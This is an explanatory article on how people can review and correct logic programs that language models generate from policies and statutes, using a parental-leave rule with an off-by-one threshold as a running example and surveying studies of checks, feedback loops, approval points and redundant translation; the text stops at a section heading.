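# Human review of AI-generated logic programs: which decisions to check and how to refine the instructions

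## How AI writes logic programs and where people can step in

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules, and software called a solver works out what follows from them. Since the 1980s researchers have used logic programs to encode rules written in ordinary language, such as statutes, tax instructions and company handbooks. For most of that time specialists wrote the logic by hand. Large language models can now draft it from the source text, and organisations can use the result to decide cases or check a chatbot's answers. A solver can prove that a decision follows from the encoded rules, but it cannot check whether those rules express what the legislator or employer meant. People have to judge that, and they can do so at several points between the source text and the decision.

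### A program for parental leave

Take a company whose handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees with "12+ months" of service. Two employees, Ana and Ben, have applied. In Prolog, a widely used logic programming language, the program could look like this:

```
applied(ana).             applied(ben).
full_time(ana).           full_time(ben).
tenure_months(ana, 18).   tenure_months(ben, 12).

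eligible(X) :- full_time(X), tenure_months(X, M), M > 12.
refused(X)  :- applied(X), \+ eligible(X).
```

The first three lines are facts. Names such as `full_time` and `tenure_months` are predicates, which stand for a property of someone or a relation between things. The last two lines are rules, in which `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables that can take any value. Under the first rule, X is eligible if X works full time and has M months of tenure, and M is greater than 12.

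A user runs the program by giving it a query. For `eligible(ana)`, the solver looks for a rule with a matching conclusion, substitutes Ana for X and checks the conditions one by one. Ana works full time, M is 18, and 18 is greater than 12, so the answer is yes. For Ben, the last condition fails because 12 is not greater than 12. No other rule leads to `eligible`, so the answer is no.

The query `refused(X)` returns Ben, although nobody wrote a rule that makes him ineligible. The sign `\+` means "the program cannot derive this", so Ben is refused because the solver could not derive that he is eligible. Treating a statement as false when the program cannot derive it is called negation as failure.

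Ben has 12 months and the handbook asks for 12 or more, so the refusal is a mistake. The solver's reasoning was correct throughout.

### Why rules go into logic at all

In the classic attempt, in 1983, a group at Imperial College London turned much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules of this type. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a student translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The complete translation came to about 500 rules, of which a small computer of the time could run about 150. The Act's first clause gives citizenship to a person born in the United Kingdom if a parent is a citizen or settled there, and the corresponding rule was deliberately given nearly the same structure so that a reader can compare the two. The system could also list the rules behind any conclusion,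 and drafters could use such a program to work out the consequences of a law before it took effect.

The group kept having to revise rules they had already written when later sections of the Act upset them, and this difficulty persists today. For example, they found that "parent" needed a date, because children can become legitimate when their parents marry. Sergot and colleagues compared their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. One can prove theorems from axioms but cannot justify the axioms as rigorously, and the group saw no alternative to trial and error.

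A language model can now read the Act and answer questions about it directly, but translating the Act into a logic program may still improve accuracy, depending on the rules. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) compared the two approaches in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy once into an answer set program, a form of logic program whose solver returns the sets of conclusions that the program supports. Four open-weight models then only had to extract the facts from each query for the solver. On 300 questions about airline baggage fees, three of the four got 94 to 100% right. With the policy text in their prompt and no solver, none of the four got above 38%. On workplace conduct rules, the solver made little difference (93 to 97% with it, 95 to 96% without), because the main difficulty is judging what someone did, and a language model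 makes that judgment in both approaches.

The income tax results in the same study are more instructive than the baggage results. All four models scored 31% with the solver and at most 10% without it. Because the models differ greatly in size, their identical scores with the solver suggest that most of the errors came from the program they shared, where a faulty rule affects every case that uses it.

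Those are modest models by current standards. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested the newest ones on American tax returns. GPT-6 got 38% of returns right when it worked straight from the taxpayer's data and the instructions, and 66% when it could also search the web. When it wrote a program from the forms and ran it, it got 95% right, and 100% after revising the program using feedback from test returns. Claude Opus 5.5 got 52.5% right with the first draft of its program, less than the 64% it got with web search, but revision raised the program's score to 95%. The comparison is a little rough because the results with and without a program probably cover different numbers of returns. The percentages without a program are multiples of 2, while those with one are multiples of 2.5.

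Unaided models score much higher on a more lenient test. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), four models that reason step by step scored between 89 and 97% on 91 tax cases. The test accepted any amount within 10% of the correct one, which is accurate enough for an estimate but not for a tax bill.

The accuracy gap may well close, but written rules would still have the advantage of staying the same until somebody edits them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same insurance questions with the same prompt in March and April 2026. Its score rose from 96.6% to 100%, although the model's name and version had not changed. A company relying on the March figure would have had no warning of the change. Simpson, Kozak and Doake sell a rule engine, so they have an interest in this argument, and their engine's perfect score on the benchmark's formal rules shows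 only that it carries out those rules faithfully. Moving to logic shifts the uncertainty from each separate answer to one text that a person can inspect.

### From the handbook to a decision

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, illustrates the whole process. It checks a chatbot's answers against a company policy using a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions all at once. Its policies are therefore similar to logic programs and need review for the same reasons.

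Source documents such as handbooks mix rules with background and disclaimers, so AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* suggests that a language model first rewrite the text as plain if-then sentences. It warns that the model may invent rules or drop exceptions during this rewrite, before any logic is written, and tells users to compare the result with the original.

The next step is to define the vocabulary, the list of things that rules may mention. For parental leave, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses two true-or-false variables, `isFullTime` and `eligibleForParentalLeave`, and a whole number, `tenureMonths`. Each has a description in ordinary language, such as the one specifying that `tenureMonths` counts "complete months" of continuous employment. These choices matter. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 recreate 95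 decision models, a kind of linked decision table, behind a Dutch government permit website. Giving GPT-5.1 the list of inputs and outputs made its versions 37 to 54% more similar in structure to the official ones. Labels that marked who does what to whom in the legal text helped far less. The generated decision models still matched the official outcome in only 51 to 53% of test scenarios on average.

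With a vocabulary in place, a language model writes the rules. AWS's rule for parental leave is

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

where `=>` means "if the first part holds, so does the second". Automatic checks follow. Software can test whether the rules parse, whether any of them contradict each other and whether sample cases come out as expected, and some systems send the failures back to the model for another attempt.

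Finally, to apply the program to a case, a language model translates a second time. Suppose an employee writes that they work full time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible for parental leave. The model turns this into `isFullTime = true`, `tenureMonths = 18` and the claim `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The solver then confirms that the claim follows from the rule. A sound rule can still lead to a wrong decision if the model makes a mistake in this translation, for instance by recording "2 years" as 2 months. In the pipeline that Nair and colleagues built, the model that extracts the facts receives only the vocabulary, not the policy, so if the vocabulary has no term for a relevant fact, the later steps can't take that fact into account.

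### Broken programs, conflicting rules and wrong meanings

Some generated programs do not run because a bracket is missing or the model has made something up. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model's first attempt relied on `ValidLicenseQ`, a function that does not exist. The computer reports such errors automatically, and nobody receives a wrong decision because of them.

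Other programs run but contain rules that conflict. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example in which one rule makes full-time employees eligible for leave and another makes employees with six months of tenure or less ineligible. Both rules apply to a full-time employee with three months of tenure, and they contradict each other. The service returns IMPOSSIBLE and lists the rules involved. A solver can find this conflict but cannot determine which rule the company wants to keep.

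The most troublesome error is a rule that runs and conflicts with nothing but differs from the intended meaning. AWS's own documentation contains an example. Its troubleshooting guide describes a source document that requires "12+ months" of tenure and a policy that lacks the requirement. The repaired rule tests for `(> tenureMonths 12)`, which excludes someone with exactly 12 months, although "12+" in ordinary English includes 12. AWS's best-practices guide has the same mismatch between a comment about leave for full-time employees "with 12+ months" and the rule beneath it, which again uses `> 12`. Elsewhere AWS phrases the requirement as "more than 12 months", which does fit the rule.

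Ben has worked for exactly 12 months, so he qualifies under `>= 12` but not under `> 12`. The error also affects employees who have worked longer than Ben, because `tenureMonths` counts only complete months. Someone who has worked for 12 months and three weeks still has the value 12. Under `> 12`, every full-time employee therefore has to complete 13 months, one more than intended.

No routine check would catch this error. The rule parses and contradicts nothing, and both versions give the same result for AWS's worked example of an employee with 18 months, as they would for a test with 6 months. Among whole numbers, the two versions differ only at 12. An edge case is a set of facts, like this one, on which two formalizations of the same text reach different conclusions. A test suite without the right edge case will keep passing a faulty rule.

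Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, had language models write Prolog for tax, baggage, housing and immigration cases. They counted programs that would not run separately from programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, and wrong answers made up a large share of the failures in every field. They also examined the hard cases that three OpenAI models failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of those errors came from applying the wrong legal rule. In the baggage cases, the models that had seen worked examples failed only on arithmetic and thresholds, the same kind of error as Ben's. Plain programming bugs were rare except in the immigration cases. All three models are older than GPT-6, so error rates should be lower today.

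People miss these errors too. In the Wolfram study, a model formalized four legal statements. Three of the results ran, and reviewers accepted them as correct although they were wrong. The mistakes were found only while the paper was being prepared.

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the program is correct either. *DeonticBench* includes reference programs that ran without errors and gave the known answer when tested. Xiao and Cai (2026) examined some of them in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. In one tax case, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law allows $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent. The program counts Bob twice and leaves out Alice. The total is still $4,000, so the tax is right, but it would be wrong for a taxpayer with no dependents or with two. Another program omits the lower limits of the income brackets, so it confirms two incorrect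 tax amounts for a return as well as the correct one.

Xiao and Cai found a related fault in the tax questions that Nair and colleagues used. The reference program leaves out an instruction to enter zero when a line comes out negative, and restoring it changes 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai did not establish that the omission affected the published scores. It could account for at most 9 of the 69 percentage points by which the solver pipeline fell short.

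### When a rule is missing

A missing rule causes harm differently from the faulty rules discussed so far, and the effect depends on the type of solver.

Suppose the handbook also grants leave to part-time employees after 24 months, but the language model missed that sentence. Carla works part time and has been there for 30 months. No rule in the Prolog program makes her eligible. Negation as failure treats anything the program can't prove as false, so `refused(X)` now returns Carla along with Ben.

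A constraint solver, by contrast, leaves the gap open. AWS's rule determines eligibility only for people who work full time and have more than 12 months, so Carla could be eligible or ineligible without breaking it. AWS distinguishes four main results for a claim. It is VALID if the rules and facts together imply it, INVALID if they imply its opposite, and SATISFIABLE if they leave both open. If the rules and facts cannot all be true together, the result is IMPOSSIBLE. The claim that Carla is eligible is SATISFIABLE, which amounts to "unknown".

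The same difference changes what happens to Ben. The AWS troubleshooting guide offers a rule that denies leave to full-time employees with 12 months or less, in addition to the rule that grants it.

| Rules for full-time staff | Prolog: is Ben eligible? | Constraint solver: "Ben is eligible" |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 months: eligible | No | SATISFIABLE (unknown) |
| The same, plus 12 months or less: not eligible | No (Prolog needs no second rule) | INVALID |
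| 12 months or more: eligible | Yes | VALID |

With the first rule alone, the constraint solver leaves Ben's case undecided, and a careful operator would look into it. The second rule was meant to make the policy complete, but it makes the solver return a definite, incorrect refusal.

Negation as failure, which treats whatever the program cannot prove as false, is sometimes a better default than "unknown". Statutes often state a general rule and then list exceptions, and negation as failure suits this pattern because it is natural to assume that no exception applies to a person unless something shows that one does. It gives the wrong result where missing information should count in someone's favour. The British Nationality Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent unless the contrary is shown. Sergot and colleagues noticed that a simple use of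 negation as failure reverses this presumption. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot derive that either parent qualifies, so it concludes that neither does and denies the child citizenship. To avoid this, they had the program ask the user for the negative information.

*The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (Kowalski, 1989) describes the general problem. A rule gives the "if" half of a definition, such as "you are eligible if these conditions hold." Negation as failure adds the "only if" half, whether or not the rule's author intended it. Kowalski's remedy was to allow negation as failure only for predicates whose list of rules someone has explicitly declared complete. The Nationality Act itself contains such a declaration, in a clause that prevents anyone from holding certain forms of citizenship except under the Act. For parental leave,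 the person who runs the leave policy is the one to ask whether the handbook's list is complete, because neither the solver nor the language model can determine that.

### Where a person can act

Ben and Carla can get the right decision in more than one way, and the people who could bring it about need different skills.

Somebody has to set the objectives. The company may consider it worse to refuse leave to an entitled employee than to grant it to one who isn't entitled, and it may want every "unknown" to go to a person. These choices determine how much a boundary error matters.

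People can also correct the vocabulary. Whoever defines `tenureMonths` decides whether an unfinished month counts and whether service before a career break counts. Having two variables for the same thing also causes problems.

A reviewer can also read the rules. Anyone who knows the notation can see that `>` doesn't match "12+ months" and quickly change it to `>=`.

Many of the people who know the policy best cannot read the notation, but they can judge the program's results on specific cases. A personnel manager who sees that the program refuses Ben will object without looking at a rule. AWS's service uses such judgments by letting a user correct the expected result of a failed test and have the system propose changes to the policy.

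The last place where people can step in is the instructions that the language model receives, including its prompts, examples and feedback. Correcting the rule helps Ben today, but if the company issues a new handbook next year and has the model translate it from scratch, the model can make the same mistake again. An instruction that "12+" means 12 or more applies the correction to the next program too.

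## Automatic checks and approval points in the pipeline

Automatic checks take little effort and can reject many bad programs before anyone has to read them, so pipelines usually run these checks before human review. They are good at catching programs that break a formal requirement, but much worse at catching programs that run yet have the wrong meaning.

### From parsing to test cases

Parsing catches syntax errors such as missing brackets, and some pipelines prevent these errors from being generated. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, had an open-weight model translate 714 sentences from software requirements into access-control rules, which state who may do what with which data. As the model generated each rule, a grammar blocked any output that would break a fixed template. All 714 results compiled,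 compared with 95.5% when the model ran without the grammar, but the share that exactly matched the reference rules barely changed (44.5% against 44.1%).

People make formal errors too. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a rule editor that rejects a developer's change if it uses a term outside the declared vocabulary or sets a threshold outside the permitted range.

Running the program can reveal errors that parsing misses. Suppose the parental-leave rule tested for `fulltime(X)` while the facts used `full_time(X)`. The program would parse, but nobody would be eligible. Clingo, a widely used ASP solver, reports predicates that are used but never defined. *ALM–ASP*, a 2026 conference paper by Rodriguez Reiners, Tarzariol and colleagues, gives the example "predicate col/1 does not occur in any rule head". This message means that a program for colouring a network refers to a list of colours that nothing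 in the program supplies.

ASP also permits checks on unfinished programs, because adding a constraint can remove answer sets but never create new ones. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2025) applies this property to logic puzzles. A puzzle that matches four dogs with four owners and four countries should start with 4! × 4! = 576 answer sets before any clues are added. The system then translates one clue at a time, favoring versions that leave fewer answer sets. If every version causes an error or leaves no answer set, it generates more versions or returns to an earlier clue. This method suits puzzles because each has exactly one solution, whereas an employee handbook has no such target number of answer sets.

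Tests compare the program's results with known answers, so whoever writes a test supplies a small part of the program's intended meaning. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses two kinds of repair request. After a syntax error, the language model receives the solver's message. If the program runs but gives a wrong answer, the model receives both that answer and the correct one. Similarly, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced automatic policy improvement for customers who have written tests in ordinary language.

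A test can fail even when the rules are correct. AWS points out that the test question may have been translated into the wrong variables or values. The expected result can also be wrong. AWS's *Address failed Automated Reasoning policy tests* describes a policy that granted leave to someone with 8 months of service, although the source required at least a year. The repair adds the condition `years_of_service >= 1.0`, and AWS reports that the test now returns INVALID. But unless another rule denies leave to people with shorter service, the result should be SATISFIABLE, as it was for Carla.

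### Conflicts, unused variables and disconnected rules

Some faults appear only when software examines the rules together. AWS produces a quality report that lists rules that may conflict. AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* warns that conflicting rules make the policy return IMPOSSIBLE for every request.

The report also lists variables that no rule uses, which the language model may still choose when it translates a question. If a policy contains both `employee_tenure_years` and `years_of_service` but its rules use only one, the model may assign an employee's 18 months to the other, or the service may return an "ambiguous translation" result.

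Disconnected rule sets are groups of rules that share no variables. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionQualityReport* treats them as a sign that a policy covers several unrelated subjects, which may be fine if a handbook deals with both leave and parking. They can also arise when the model gives one concept two names, so a rule about leave no longer connects to the rule that defines full-time work. A person has to decide which explanation applies.

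*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to catch access-control rules that cannot be right. It checks that each condition allows at least one request but not every request, and that the conditions for one kind of permission can all hold together. If they can't, the system removes conditions one by one until it finds a smallest set that contradicts itself.

Structural checks miss most errors of meaning. Habib and Zhang's previous system ran five such checks, including tests for conflicts and duplicates. To test them, the developers inserted 120 errors into correct policies. Each error gave access to too much data, such as a whole patient record where the source allowed only the patient's identifier. Habib and colleagues report that the checks caught 11 of the 120 errors (9.2%) and missed the rest, which were in well-formed policies.

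### Feedback loops with a solver

A pipeline can return the results of these checks to the language model and ask for another draft. Ishay and Lee (2026) built such a loop in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*. The model writes an ASP program, Clingo runs it, and the model reads the output and revises the program until it accepts a result or reaches the limit on revisions.

Five language models from 2025 attempted grid puzzles, unusual Sudokus, planning problems and questions about rules with exceptions. The models averaged 51.3% when they answered directly, 54.6% when they wrote an ASP program without revising it, and 78.0% when they revised the program. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.9% without ASP and 93.9% with ASP and revision, and needed fewer than one revision per problem on average.

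Almost all of the improvement came from fixing programs that did not compile. Ishay and Lee sorted the failures of the four reasoning models on the grid puzzles and Sudokus:

| Fault in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Runs out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Has no answer set | 116 | 104 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 117 | 127 |

Programs that gave a wrong answer became slightly more common, probably because syntax errors had hidden other faults in the same programs. Programs without an answer set are difficult to repair because the solver reports that no solution exists but doesn't identify the rule that caused the problem.

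The model itself decides when to stop, and it sometimes accepts a wrong result. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3, the weakest of the five models. Current models should do better.

Revision also couldn't make up for an unsuitable logic. When Ishay and Lee replaced ASP with a constraint solver in the same loop, the solver returned "unknown" for 94.5% of one set of questions about default rules, though that was the right answer for only a third of the set. Constraint solvers have no direct equivalent of negation as failure, which default rules need.

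Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues divide the work in ALM-ASP between two agents, which are language models that can use tools. The Modeler writes and edits the program. The Validator compares the program with the original problem description, and can read and run it but not change it. The Modeler retains information from earlier rounds, while the Validator starts each round without it. In the network-colouring example, the Modeler might write that each node has at most one colour. This program runs, but it allows uncoloured nodes. The Validator can detect this and request a rule that requires exactly one colour per node. The experiments allowed up to five rounds.

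The comparison below uses GPT-5 throughout. CP-Agent is a single agent that writes, runs and corrects its own program. CP-Bench Hard contains the ten problems from a larger benchmark that had previously required the most tool calls from CP-Agent. The other rows give solved instances from an annual programming contest.

| | ALM-ASP | CP-Agent | GPT-5 without a solver | Best human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
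| CP-Bench Hard | 10/10 | 9/10 | not tested | not applicable |
| Contest 2021 | 20/50 | 10/50 | 10/50 | 50/50 |
| Contest 2022 | 40/50 | 38/50 | 30/50 | 50/50 |
| Contest 2023 | 10/25 | 15/25 | 5/25 | 10/25 |

Access to a solver clearly helps, but there is less evidence that a separate Validator does. Nine of the ten hard problems passed in the first round, so the Validator's objections changed the outcome of only one, which took 52 minutes. On an unsolved problem from 2021, the two agents used about 877,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes. Both agents also ran on the same model, so they could misread the problem in the same way.

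### Critics that calculate and critics that judge

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline that separates the two kinds of checking. The pipeline turns an AI agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into access policies written in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. A "hard critic" is ordinary software that checks the syntax, compares every term with the vocabulary, and looks for contradictions and for policies that have no effect. It always gives the same result for the same policy. A "soft critic" is a language model that uses a list of criteria to judge whether the policy matches the source text. Both critics send the problems they find back to the model that writes the policy.

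Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had hand-coded 23 of those rules. Of 49 recorded runs that used manipulative prompts and had passed the hand-coded rules, the generated policy blocked 42. With the agents' standard tools and no manipulation, it also blocked all 89 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. The rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation first. The agents may have skipped these steps, or the formalization may have been too strict. The study doesn't show which, because it counts blocked runs without comparing them with human decisions. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off policies that block too much.

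A model acting as judge can find errors that structural checks miss. Habib and colleagues' system extracts a rule, turns it back into English with a template, and has a model compare the result with the source sentence. The researchers found 31 errors in the 714 translated sentences. The complete check flagged 26 of them while sending only 10.5% of the sentences, about 75, to a person, so five errors would remain if that person corrected every flagged one.

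Translating rules back into English cannot reveal a missing rule, because there is nothing to translate. Habib and colleagues therefore added simple word checks. One flags a sentence containing a word such as "may" or "must" if the system has recorded no permission or duty for it. This check matters because, in 18 of the 31 errors, the model recorded a permission or duty only as a statement about what belongs to what.

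A judge's approval still means only that a model found the rule consistent with its own reading of the text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its evaluation has this limit, because it measures agreement with a model's interpretation, not with an independent human specification. A pipeline can also compare several formalizations of the same text, since disagreement between them is another sign of a problem.

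Judging rules one at a time misses problems in how they relate, such as duplicates. *SAGE* (2026) extracted 3,896 rules from 115 documents. Its model judge approved 71.4% and sent the other 28.6% to human reviewers. It rejected none because the system leaves uncertain cases to people. A separate consistency check then removed 117 duplicates, including 84 that the judge had approved, which left 1,081 rules for people to review.

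### AgenticDomiKnowS

An approval point is a step at which the pipeline stops until a person accepts, edits or rejects its output. *An Agentic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Programming* (Nafar, Chigurupati and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail. Its system, AgenticDomiKnowS, writes programs for DomiKnowS, a Python library that makes the predictions of machine-learning models obey logical rules, such as "if A increases B and B increases C, then A increases C". The program stores its concepts, relations and rules in a "graph". DomiKnowS enforces the rules by numerical optimisation instead of running a logic program, but someone still has to check what the rules mean.

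The user describes the task in ordinary language, and the system retrieves five similar programs as examples. A design agent drafts the graph, an execution agent runs it and records any errors, and a reviewer agent critiques its meaning. If the execution agent or the reviewer agent objects, the draft goes back to the design agent with their notes. The loop ends when both approve or when the draft limit is reached, which was three in the published runs.

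Then a person sees the code, both verdicts and the error log. If the person accepts the graph, the pipeline moves on to the code that connects it to data. If not, the person explains the problem in ordinary language. The system deletes the agents' earlier notes, resets the attempt count and restarts the loop with the person's comments. Because the loop can end without agreement, the person may receive a graph that the agents never approved.

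Nafar and colleagues ran the loop three times on each of 12 tasks, which gave 36 runs per model. Two annotators examined the resulting graphs and accepted redundant rules as long as they did no harm:

| Model | Correct | Correct but with redundant rules | Total semantically correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 44% | 25% | 69% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning (deployed) | 61% | 25% | 86% |
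| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 69% | 14% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69% | 19% | 89% |
| Kimi K2 | 86% | 11% | 97% |

Kimi K2 was too slow for an interactive website, so Nafar and colleagues deployed GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. GPT-5 failed in five of its 36 runs. Four of the failed runs produced graphs with syntax errors, which would appear in the error log, and the fifth produced a graph that ran but had the wrong meaning.

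The detailed results suggest that the agents' verdicts can help a person decide which graphs to check. With the deployed model, the reviewer agent objected to all three drafts in eight runs, and all five failures were among them. The other 28 graphs were semantically correct. But both agents approved two semantically wrong graphs, one produced by GPT-5 with medium reasoning and the other by DeepSeek R1.

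Six people then tried the system, three of whom already knew DomiKnowS. Each attempted three tasks, and 17 of the 18 attempts succeeded, each taking 4 to 20 minutes. Nafar and colleagues say such programs often take hours to write by hand, but they did not time a comparison group. They also did not measure whether reviewers caught wrong rules, and participants unfamiliar with DomiKnowS were told to skip the optional prompts for feedback and code editing. Among the experienced users, they mention only one who asked for a revised graph. The study shows the system is quick to use, but it provides almost no evidence about the approval point as a safeguard.

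### Approving rules, stages or finished programs

A pipeline can require approval after each rule, after each stage, or once at the end. The choice affects how much work people must redo when they find an error and which errors they can see.

In AutoCedar, a system built by Vatsa and colleagues, a reviewer approves each condition of a policy before a language model writes the policy. The reviewer, who may be a person or a model, sees each condition in plain English next to its source sentence. A solver then checks the written policy against the approved conditions. In their example, a musician shares an album online, and the rules let band members and the producer download tracks. If the reviewer later decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this album, the system reopens that condition and adds the missing term to the vocabulary. The other three conditions stay approved.

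This makes errors easy to correct if someone notices them. In 178 of 200 test cases, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference policy, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. In the remaining 19, the policy correctly implemented approved conditions that were wrong, so the solver accepted it. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

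Mistakes in the vocabulary are especially hard to detect later. If the vocabulary records only that someone has the role "band member", members of any band can download the album. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none of them can reveal the problem.

Another weakness of approving rules individually is that two sensible rules can conflict. *GUIDE* addresses this by letting a developer accept, edit or drop each rule, then showing what the approved rules imply together.

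Approving work by stage means fewer interruptions. In *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems*, Simonazzi and Dal Palù generate Prolog rules for a program that writes sentences from data. One agent writes example sentences, another derives a plan from them, and a third turns the plan into Prolog. A person can inspect and correct the result of each step. For example, the plan might say that English uses "since" with dates and "for" with durations. Someone who knows English but not Prolog can correct a mistake in that line before any code depends on it. Simonazzi and Dal Palù observed that the models sometimes proposed inconsistent or overly general rules, but did not measure how often reviewers caught these. For long documents, AWS similarly recommends building and testing a policy one section at a time, so that a new problem can be traced to the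 latest section.

Corrections can be easy even when approval comes at the end. In Habib and colleagues' system, each rule keeps a link to its source sentence, and the exported policy remains a draft until a person resolves every flag. The person corrects the affected rule in the template, and ordinary software rebuilds the policy in seconds without calling a language model. Without such links, the person may have to reread the whole program or generate it again, which can change rules that were already right.

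| Approval of | Work needed to correct an error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule | Revise the rule and anything that depends on it | Many decisions, and conflicts between rules are hard to see |
| Each stage | Redo that stage before later ones build on it | An accepted mistake carries over into every later stage |
| Finished program, with links to the source | Correct one rule and rebuild | The reviewer may see only the rules that the checks flagged |
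| Finished program, without links | Reread or regenerate the whole program | Regeneration can change correct rules |

Recording an exception is sometimes a better response to a bad result than making a small correction to the rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes software that reviews contracts against company policy. When users question a finding, they first determine whether the fault lies in the facts the software extracted, the way it combined the conditions, or the legal judgment about that contract. In one case, the rule had worked as written, but the finding needed no action in that contract. The reviewers recorded an exception and left the rule unchanged because narrowing it could have hidden real problems in later contracts.

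Once a program is in use, correcting the rule is only part of the work. If the company discovers the `> 12` error after a year, it can quickly change the rule to `>= 12`, but it must also find everyone it wrongly refused, and some of them may no longer be able to take the leave.

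## Using disagreement to find ambiguous rules

A company that has discovered the `> 12` error will want to know which of its other rules have similar problems, but reading them all is slow. To narrow the search, it can have language models formalize the same text several times and use a solver to find cases on which the drafts differ. People then review only those cases. If one draft of the parental-leave rule tests for `tenureMonths > 12` and another for `tenureMonths >= 12`, the solver returns the value 12, and the personnel manager can decide, without knowing formal logic, whether a full-time employee with exactly 12 months qualifies.

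The main advantage of comparing drafts is that it doesn't require a correct version, which nobody has for a new handbook or statute. But reviewers can waste time on trivial differences between drafts of a clear text. The method also misses errors when every draft misreads an unclear text in the same way.

### Amazon's redundant translation

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks compare translations in every decision. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how. Several language models, three in their tests, translate the same chatbot exchange into logic. Each translation consists of pairs of a premise P (the facts of the case) and a conclusion C (what the chatbot claims follows from them). For each pair, a solver counts how many translations support it:

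```
confidence(P, C) = (number of translations that imply "if P then C"
                    and do not imply that P is false)
                   / (number of translations)
```

The condition about P being false is needed because logic treats an "if" statement with a false premise as true. Without this condition, a translation that ruled out P would support any conclusion.

Suppose an employee writes that they work full time and have been there for 2 years, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible for leave. Two models record 24 months and the third records 2 months:

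| Model | Premise | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full time, `tenureMonths = 24` | eligible | 2/3 |
| 2 | full time, `tenureMonths = 24` | eligible | 2/3 |
| 3 | full time, `tenureMonths = 2` | eligible | 1/3 |

By default the service requires a confidence of 3/3, so it would return "ambiguous translation" here. It also shows two of the conflicting translations, with a set of facts that fits one but not the other. If the threshold were 2/3, it would accept the reading of 24 months and check it against the policy.

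The solver compares what the translations mean, not how they are written. If the third model had written `tenureMonths >= 24`, its translation would cover everyone with 24 months or more. It would therefore support the other two models' pair, which would reach 3/3.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, 377 of them correct, about 59 source documents. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions. Language models had formalized the policies, and nobody had reviewed them.

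| Setting | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the service approves. Soundness is one minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that approves very little will score well, and one that approves nothing will score 100%. A checker that approved 179 of these answers at random, as many as the service approved under full agreement, would wrongly approve about 59 and still score 96.5%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention" and report recall for that reason.

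Requiring full agreement removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. The share of approvals that were wrong fell from 7.8% to 5.6%, which is a modest improvement for losing almost half of the correct approvals. It may still be worthwhile for a bank or an insurer, where a wrong approval can be expensive, as long as someone deals with the other 1,510 decisions.

Disagreement over a single question can also reveal a problem in the policy. When a language model revised answers using the service's feedback, it made 69% of the SATISFIABLE answers valid within five rounds, but only 25% of the answers with ambiguous translations. An and colleagues found that revising the policy worked better for ambiguous translations, because the cause could be a missing or duplicate variable.

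None of this helps Ben, because all three models would record his 12 months correctly, the confidence would be 3/3, and the service would apply the faulty rule. The pipeline has to formalize the handbook more than once to find the error in the rule.

### Comparing drafts of the same law

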